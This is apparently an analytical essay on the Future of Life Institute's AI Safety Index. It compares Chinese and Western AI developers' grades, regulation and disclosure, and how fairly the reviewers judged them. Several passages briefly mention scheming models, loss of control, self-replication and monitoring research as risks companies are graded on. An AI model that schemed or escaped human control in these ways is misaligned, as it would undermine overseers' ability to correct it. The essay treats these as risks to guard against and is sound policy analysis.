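A zero means that every reviewer gave the company an F, so xAI, Meta and Z.ai, which scored above zero, must each have received at least one passing grade. Meta and xAI averaged about a quarter of a point more than the Chinese companies, which contributed 0.04 of their 0.10 overall lead. But Z.ai scored the same as Meta, and the two companies that scored zero had neither published a strategy nor responded to the survey. The scores fit a difference in disclosure at least as well as a difference in nationality.

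xAI's first place is odd, given that Meta had published six relevant papers by then and xAI none. Reviewers may have given xAI some credit for Musk's warnings about AI, or for its new safety framework.

The institute did not publish domain scores in July 2026. Since an F covers averages from 0 to just under 0.7, existential safety could not have added as much as 0.12 points to either side's overall lead. If both sides had the same average in the domain, it narrowed the gap, because including the same score in two unequal averages brings them closer together. In that case, excluding the domain would increase the lead of Meta and xAI over the Chinese companies from 0.25 to 0.29.

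### What leaders say about superintelligence

The index records leaders' statements under information sharing, but they are also relevant here because executives who expect superintelligence have less excuse for lacking a plan. In December, one reviewer called the industry's race toward AGI without credible safeguards a "foundational hypocrisy".

That criticism especially fits xAI. Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, put the chance of it going bad at 10% to 20% in 2024, and told jurors in his 2026 court case against OpenAI's Sam Altman that it could kill everyone. He has also said that AI, not humans, will be in charge in the long term. Yet the institute found no more safety research at xAI than at Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calls warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". He argues that AI's influence on how people think and vote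 is the greater near-term danger, and that some large companies exaggerate existential risk to win rules that shut out smaller competitors.

Mark Zuckerberg's views on existential risk were long closer to Arthur Mensch's than to Elon Musk's. In 2024 Zuckerberg called deception by AI a longer-term, theoretical risk and said Meta focused more on the risks it could see today. Meta has talked more about catastrophic risk since it reorganized its AI leadership in 2025. Before joining Meta, Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, co-wrote a paper warning that superintelligence could help rogue actors make biological weapons.

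Musk and Zuckerberg reacted differently when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a call to slow the development of the most advanced AI, in September 2026. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Musk replied "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Altman went further and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators.

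Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position is consistent with Meta's framework, under which each company decides when its own models are safe enough.

Musk sounds more worried than Zuckerberg, but Meta has published more research than xAI, tested its models more thoroughly, and says it delayed one of them. So a leader's stated concern is a poor guide to what the company does. Musk's agreement with Amodei will mean more if xAI lets outside evaluators in or slows a release.

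Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai has the clearest gap between its leaders' statements and its published work. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the public call to prohibit superintelligence, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, has acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks, but the company itself rarely discusses the subject.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, seldom speaks in public. One of its researchers, Chen Deli, told a state-backed conference that he was optimistic about AI but pessimistic about its effect on society, mainly because of job losses. Alibaba Cloud's leaders rarely mention extreme risks. Both companies are hard to accuse of hypocrisy because they say little publicly about these risks, but that doesn't make their models easier to control.

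### The charge of "complete passivity"

In its recommendations, the Future of Life Institute uses the same wording for the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, saying that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. It instead advises xAI to build a safety team and Mistral to stop playing down the risk.

The charge has some force, because the Chinese government has given companies little specific guidance in this area. According to the institute's summary, no Chinese law, technical standard or draft rule covers it, only speeches and policy documents. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which says AI must always remain under human control and warns of risks to humanity's survival. That principle does not tell a company how to detect a scheming model.

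Companies are better placed than governments to do the early research on monitoring methods, because they can observe a model and run experiments on it during training, before any regulator or customer sees it. Someone must develop these methods before a government can require good monitoring. If Z.ai and DeepSeek leave this research to others, they will depend on Western companies or universities for methods that may not suit their own models.

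Calling deference to government "passivity" understates the case for it. A company can rewrite the rules it sets for itself, and all four of the top companies have weakened their promises to pause. The institute concludes that safety can no longer rest on self-governance and needs external verification. A regulator can bind every company in its country, so no company has to fall behind its domestic competitors by being careful. It is also reasonable to think a private company shouldn't decide by itself how much risk to impose on the public.

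The leading companies also rely on collective action. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. This would be very difficult to arrange without governments. Unlike the Chinese companies, Anthropic and OpenAI publish a good deal of safety research.

Evidence that the Chinese companies are deferring to their government is also limited. The institute found no public strategy at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, but its existential safety sheet does not quote either company as saying that the government should handle the problem. The institute also found no public strategy at Mistral, and the reviewers did not accuse Mistral of deferring to the French government or the EU. The reviewers may have known more about the Chinese companies than the sheet contains,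 but on this evidence deference is only one possible explanation for the companies' silence.

Politics may also make Chinese developers reluctant to publish plans for handling AI that escapes human control. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly needs government approval to speak to the media. But politics cannot be the whole explanation, since Alibaba's researchers published their account of ROME and Z.ai's chief executive signed an international call for a ban.

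If Z.ai's survey answers are true, "complete passivity" is inaccurate for the company. Z.ai reports an internal plan and active monitoring, and elsewhere in the same report the institute praises it for building some proactive safety research into its products. In December, the institute had listed Z.ai's willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency as progress. Deferring in an emergency is different from leaving all the preparation to the government, but the institute didn't distinguish between them in its July recommendation. It would be fairer to criticize Z.ai for publishing almost nothing that others could check or use.

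### Is the domain fair?

Someone who regards superintelligence as remote or speculative could object that this domain imposes one community's priorities on everyone else. The Future of Life Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks, and it devotes a sixth of the grade to them. It acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential risk strategy, so a company could comply with all of them and still fail this domain.

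The institute says that the companies it assesses aim to build AGI or superintelligence, and that several expect to succeed within two to five years. It argues that a company pursuing such a system should have a plan to control it. A reviewer can accept this argument without believing that superintelligence is close, or even possible, because it is based on the companies' own ambitions. An inspector would similarly ask a firm planning a nuclear reactor how it intended to shut the reactor down.

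In December the institute also let companies either present a credible plan or make clear that they did not intend to pursue such systems. This makes the domain considerably fairer, but only if reviewers give credit for the second option.

Mistral is harder to judge. Mensch has said that he doesn't believe in AGI and that talk of it is "about creating God". If Mistral isn't trying to build AGI, it is odd to fail it for having no plan to control it. But Mensch's disbelief doesn't commit Mistral to avoiding AGI, and the company could keep making its models more capable and reach a dangerous level unintentionally. To use the exemption properly, Mistral would have to say which abilities it will not develop and how it would know if a model had acquired them.

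The argument from ambition applies more clearly to Meta, which named its AI division after superintelligence. It should also apply to DeepSeek, which the institute credits with investing in "superintelligence-level research". The existential safety sheet does not state Alibaba Cloud's own aims, and it would be fairer if it did. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the company rather than its nationality. The Chinese government's own framework also expresses concern about losing control of AI, so that concern is not unique to the West.

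Removing the domain would also change the comparison between countries very little. The next table gives the possible range of each company's July 2026 score without the domain, based on the scores each letter grade can represent.

| Company | Published score | Score without existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.85 to 2.93 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.40 to 2.48 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.15 to 2.21 |
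| Meta | 1.32 | 1.44 to 1.58 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.92 to 1.06 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.90 to 1.04 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.26 to 0.40 |

Anthropic would rise from a C+ to a B-, and xAI might narrowly pass. DeepSeek and Mistral would still fail. Only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud could change places in the ranking, so no Chinese company would overtake a Western one or fall behind one.

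## Chinese regulation and the graders' standpoint

The strongest argument for the China-specific explanation is that Chinese developers submit their safety documents to a regulator, so the index's reviewers never see them. If those documents covered the same topics as Western frameworks and system cards, the low Chinese grades would reflect only where companies submit their documents.

Writing about China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems but take different forms in each. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the Chinese form includes the work the index grades, which depends on what the filings have to contain.

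### What Chinese law requires of a provider

The central rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 2023. They cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't apply to research or a company's internal use of a model. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete two procedures with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Providers file through the regulator's local offices. Z.ai files its GLM models in Beijing, and Alibaba files Qwen in Zhejiang province.

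One procedure is algorithm filing, in which the provider tells the regulator what its algorithm does and how it works. The other is a security assessment before public launch, in which the provider checks its training data, keeps records of where the data came from and tests whether the model refuses the requests it should. The regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the process, but not the assessments.

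Assessors use a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" means it is recommended rather than mandatory, but the Future of Life Institute explains that regulators use it to judge whether a provider has met the binding measures, so a company that ignores it may fail the assessment.

The standard developed from a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, which illustrates what an assessment involves. The document listed 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of people's rights. Providers needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

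xAI set the same 5% limit in its December 2025 framework, but its questions were about biology and chemistry that could help with weapons, while the Chinese document was mostly about content that is illegal, offensive or politically unacceptable. The Chinese rule was also stricter in one respect, because it penalized models for refusing too much.

Once a service is running, its provider must label the output with visible and hidden markers and report serious incidents. The regulator can fine a provider up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its turnover, suspend the service, remove it from app stores or revoke its license. Users can sue, and some violations are crimes.

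Newer rules on chatbots that imitate people took effect on 15 July 2026, six weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) shows that companies were changing their products before the deadline. Binding rules do influence Chinese developers, but these ones concern people's relationships with chatbots, not weapons or loss of control.

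### What the law leaves out

The Future of Life Institute found no national rule or standard in China, binding or recommended, that explicitly addresses frontier risks, meaning severe dangers from the most capable models. A Shenzhen regulation requires an assessment before high-risk applications launch, but it doesn't specify the risks and doesn't apply to the three graded companies' models, which are filed in Beijing or Zhejiang.

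A draft standard from Shanghai comes closer, naming malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as possible dangers of large models. It also describes how to set up an evaluation committee, choose the tests and report the results, including false alarms and missed cases. But it requires evaluators to measure only help with cyberattacks, and it had no legal force when the institute reviewed it.

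The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a national policy document from 2025, is broader but equally non-binding. It recommends regular safety tests with goals and scope defined in advance. It also calls for attention to AI's knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and for developers to test regularly for the risk of losing control of their models. These recommendations overlap heavily with the index's dangerous-capability evaluations.

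A Chinese company can therefore meet its legal duties without testing for biological weapons or loss of control. If reviewers could read every filing, they would learn a great deal about refusals and training data and might raise some grades for current harms, but they might not find anything that would change an F for risk assessment.

The framework also weakens the idea that Chinese companies skip these tests because their government has different concerns, since the government recommends the tests. None of the three companies has published a risk assessment with results. They may have tested in private, or they may pay much less attention to guidance than to rules that carry penalties.

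The institute also points out in its notes to reviewers that American companies tend to make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies often face draft laws and standards that have not yet come into force. It isn't obvious which companies are more likely to follow. All four of the top American companies have weakened their promises to pause, so voluntary commitments don't automatically deserve more credit than government drafts. But outsiders can at least learn from a published framework what a company has promised, which they can't learn from a draft standard.

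### American and European duties

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not impose fines under them until a year later.

| | China | California (SB 53) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure before launch | Filing and security assessment | Published report at or before launch | Notice to the Commission for the largest models |
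| Assessment of catastrophic risk | Recommended | Developer must follow its own framework and summarize the results | Required for models with "systemic risk" |
| Who sees the documents | Regulator | Public | Mainly the EU's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which the Future of Life Institute groups with state laws that are in force or due to take effect, imposes a similar duty and also requires independent audits. Neither Meta nor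 xAI has an independent audit of its framework.

Chinese law gives the state more control over a launch than California law does, and allows much larger fines. California requires less of companies before release, but they must publicly explain their approach to catastrophic risk. Companies earn credit on the index mostly for this kind of public disclosure, so one could be closely supervised in China and still have little evidence to show the reviewers.

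SB 53 defines a large developer by its annual revenue, which must exceed $500 million, and by the computing power used to train its models. Nationality is not part of the definition. Alibaba easily meets the revenue test, so the law could in principle apply to it if it trains a large enough model.

### Do Meta and xAI publish because they have to?

Meta and xAI promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Both published their first ones before California passed SB 53, so legal pressure can't explain why they did.

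The law seems to have influenced later versions of xAI's framework. xAI released the second version on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and adopted California's definition of a catastrophe. The third version, from June 2026, resembles the EU's code of practice. It covers the four risks that the code requires signatories to always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also includes the code's requirements to define risk tiers, leave a margin for safety and proceed only if the risk is acceptable. xAI had signed the chapter containing these rules, and the Commission was due to gain the power to impose fines about a month later.

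The Future of Life Institute also connects the fuller frameworks with approaching American and European deadlines. The companies might have published something without those deadlines, but the law now makes it harder for Meta or xAI to withdraw a framework, and no Chinese rule puts the same pressure on DeepSeek. Part of the gap in this domain may therefore come from the lack of a legal duty to publish in China, rather than from Chinese culture or a habit of secrecy.

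Mistral is a test case for this argument. It signed the EU code in full and still received an F for safety frameworks, which suggests that strict Western regulation is not enough to get companies to publish them. The institute uses the term "European dissonance" to describe the EU leading in AI safety regulation while its top AI company came last.

Mistral's F conflicts less with the EU code than it seems to, because the code doesn't require companies to publish their full frameworks. Signatories give them to the AI Office and publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Mistral may have submitted a framework that reviewers could not see. Its F would then have the same cause that defenders of the Chinese companies suggest for theirs, which is that the regulator receives the documents and keeps them private.

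Alternatively, Mistral may have written no framework, since the Commission could not yet fine it when reviewers were grading. Either way, the case suggests that regulation raises this grade mainly when it requires publication. The next edition will be more informative because it will cover a period when the Commission can enforce the Act.

### When reviewers received the notes on Chinese law

The July 2025 edition had no structured notes on Chinese law, so the Future of Life Institute added them in December 2025. The notes summarize binding laws, local rules, voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance, with a separate section for each domain.

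Both Chinese companies in the index at the time gained at least half a point in December. Their grades by domain help show whether the notes caused these gains.

| Domain | Z.ai, July 2025 | Z.ai, Dec 2025 | DeepSeek, July 2025 | DeepSeek, Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | D+ | F | D |
| Current harms | D | D | D | D+ |
| Safety frameworks | F | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
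| Governance and accountability | D+ | D | D+ | D |
| Information sharing | D | C- | F | C- |

Z.ai's largest rise was in risk assessment, where the notes could have helped it least because, according to the notes, no binding national rule or standard addressed frontier risks. The Future of Life Institute has a better explanation for the rise: Z.ai had disclosed more about its testing. Reviewers praised it as the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. By July 2026, Z.ai reported no outside testing of its new model before release, and its grade returned to an F. Both grade changes fit what the company did and disclosed better than they fit a change in how reviewers understood China.

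The notes may have helped DeepSeek more. Its information-sharing grade rose from an F to a C-, which added at least 0.17 points to its overall score. Reviewers acknowledged that Chinese companies must report incidents and commended DeepSeek's work on national safety standards. They would have been less likely to give credit for either without an explanation of the Chinese system. But the institute also added three indicators to this domain in December, so the notes can't account for the whole rise.

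Both companies' governance grades fell one step despite the notes. DeepSeek's information-sharing grade then dropped to a D- in July 2026, when reviewers had an updated version of the notes. If misunderstanding of Chinese law had been the main cause of the low marks, the improvement should have lasted longer.

### Did Chinese law raise the marks?

In July 2026 the institute told Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". The more natural reading is that much of the credit they received was for things the law required, not that regulation excuses their low grades. The remark contrasts regulation with leadership and comes straight after a complaint that the companies have no published framework.

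The December edition supports this reading. In it, the Future of Life Institute wrote that mandatory labeling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

The size of the benefit is uncertain, but assuming equal weights, moving from no credit to full credit would add at most roughly 0.08 points to the overall score for watermarking and 0.07 for incident reporting. Without the full 0.15 points, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would have scored 0.73 and 0.72 in July 2026, just enough for a D-. DeepSeek would have scored 0.32, almost exactly the same as Mistral.

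Chinese law may also have raised benchmark scores, since it requires providers to train their models to refuse many kinds of requests. Z.ai had the best result of any company on AIR-Bench, which is based partly on government rules. But DeepSeek, under the same laws, did only about as well as xAI. The law probably sets a minimum for some behavior, and what a company does beyond that makes a large difference.

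Whether legally required measures deserve credit is debatable. A label protects users equally well whether a company adds it voluntarily or to avoid a fine, so an index of outcomes should count it. An index of corporate responsibility could reasonably give more credit for voluntary effort. In its remark, the institute leans toward favoring voluntary effort, but to be consistent it would also have to discount Meta's and xAI's frameworks, because American and European law makes them compulsory.

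### Documents, language and the panel

The index relies mostly on public documents, which disadvantages any company that discloses information mainly to a regulator. Language could add to the problem, since a researcher who searched only in English might miss a Chinese policy or technical paper. The institute's staff clearly use some Chinese sources, since their notes link to the original texts of local regulations, but small notices on company websites are harder to find than laws.

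If the institute had overlooked a company's framework, the company could easily have corrected it. Z.ai answered the institute's survey and could have pointed to any framework published in Chinese, yet the institute still found none. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud didn't answer, so an oversight is more likely in their cases, but researchers who follow Chinese AI would probably have noticed a full framework from either company.

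Only one of the seven reviewers in July 2026, Yi Zeng, was based in China. The others worked mainly in North America or Britain. Zeng joined for the December 2025 edition, which also introduced the notes on Chinese law, so outsiders can't separate his influence from that of the notes. They also can't tell whether he graded Chinese companies more generously or more harshly than his colleagues did.

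If four people grade each domain and one of them gives a company a full point more than the others do in every domain, the company's overall score rises by 0.25, which equals Meta and xAI's whole lead over the Chinese companies in July 2026. A panel with several Chinese members might therefore rank the lower group differently, but it would be much less likely to close the gap of about 1.6 points between that group and the leading three.

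Earlier panels provide a partial check on whether Western reviewers are biased against Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* lists seven reviewers, none of them at a Chinese institution, and they placed Z.ai above both xAI and Meta. The July 2025 panel also had no reviewer based in China, and it placed Z.ai below both. Western panels evidently don't always rank a Chinese company last, but two editions with different evidence can't rule out a smaller bias.

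The reviewers' shared outlook may matter more than their nationality. Several work on alignment or the risk of human extinction, and the institute acknowledges that panelists' backgrounds shape their judgments. A panel of consumer protection specialists might give more weight to labeling and harmful content, which Chinese law covers in detail. This would probably raise the Chinese companies' ratings and lower xAI's.

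### Musk's money and the institute's own causes

The grades show little sign that the Future of Life Institute favors xAI. The question is fair, because Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, eight years before he founded the company. But xAI received a failing grade in July 2026, scored about half a point lower than in the previous edition, and drew some of the panel's harshest comments. Outside reviewers assign the grades, and the institute says it chose them partly because they had no conflicts of interest.

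The institute's influence is easier to see in its choice of indicators. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement against building superintelligence until it is safe. With equal weights, the two together could raise a company's overall score by up to 0.14 points. Grading companies on their support for the grader's own campaign is questionable, even if the campaign is a good one.

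This doesn't work against Chinese companies in particular. Z.ai answered the survey, and its chief executive signed the statement, which reviewers counted in its favor. Of the companies in the lower group, Z.ai gained most clearly from these two indicators.

### Does the criticism serve American competitors?

Low safety ratings for Chinese models can benefit American companies. A customer deciding between a free Chinese model and a paid American one may choose the American one after reading that the Chinese developer failed a safety assessment. Governments can also cite such findings when they restrict foreign technology. Some of the critics have a stake in the result, including the US government and Anthropic, which sells competing models.

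A more serious version of the charge is that, whatever anyone's motives, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind get high grades partly because of the choice of criteria. These three published safety frameworks before any of the other graded companies did, so an index that rewards such documents might simply measure how closely other companies imitate them.

The Chinese government endorses some of the same practices that the graders look for, including attention to weapons knowledge and tests for loss of control, so these concerns aren't uniquely American. Publishing the results, however, is more common in the West.

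The index is also poorly suited to promoting American companies. It gave no American company more than a C+, ranked xAI below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and included criticism of Anthropic's military work. The charge is more convincing against evaluations that compare Chinese models only with the best American ones, as CAISI did in 2025.

When a tester has a stake in the result, there is good reason to repeat the test, and open weights make DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models easier to retest than most companies' models. A university in Beijing or Paris could run the same attacks on V4 or GLM-5 and publish the results. The companies could respond to the charge most directly by releasing the parts of their security assessments that wouldn't help attackers. Reviewers could then judge how much of the missing evidence had been in the regulator's files.
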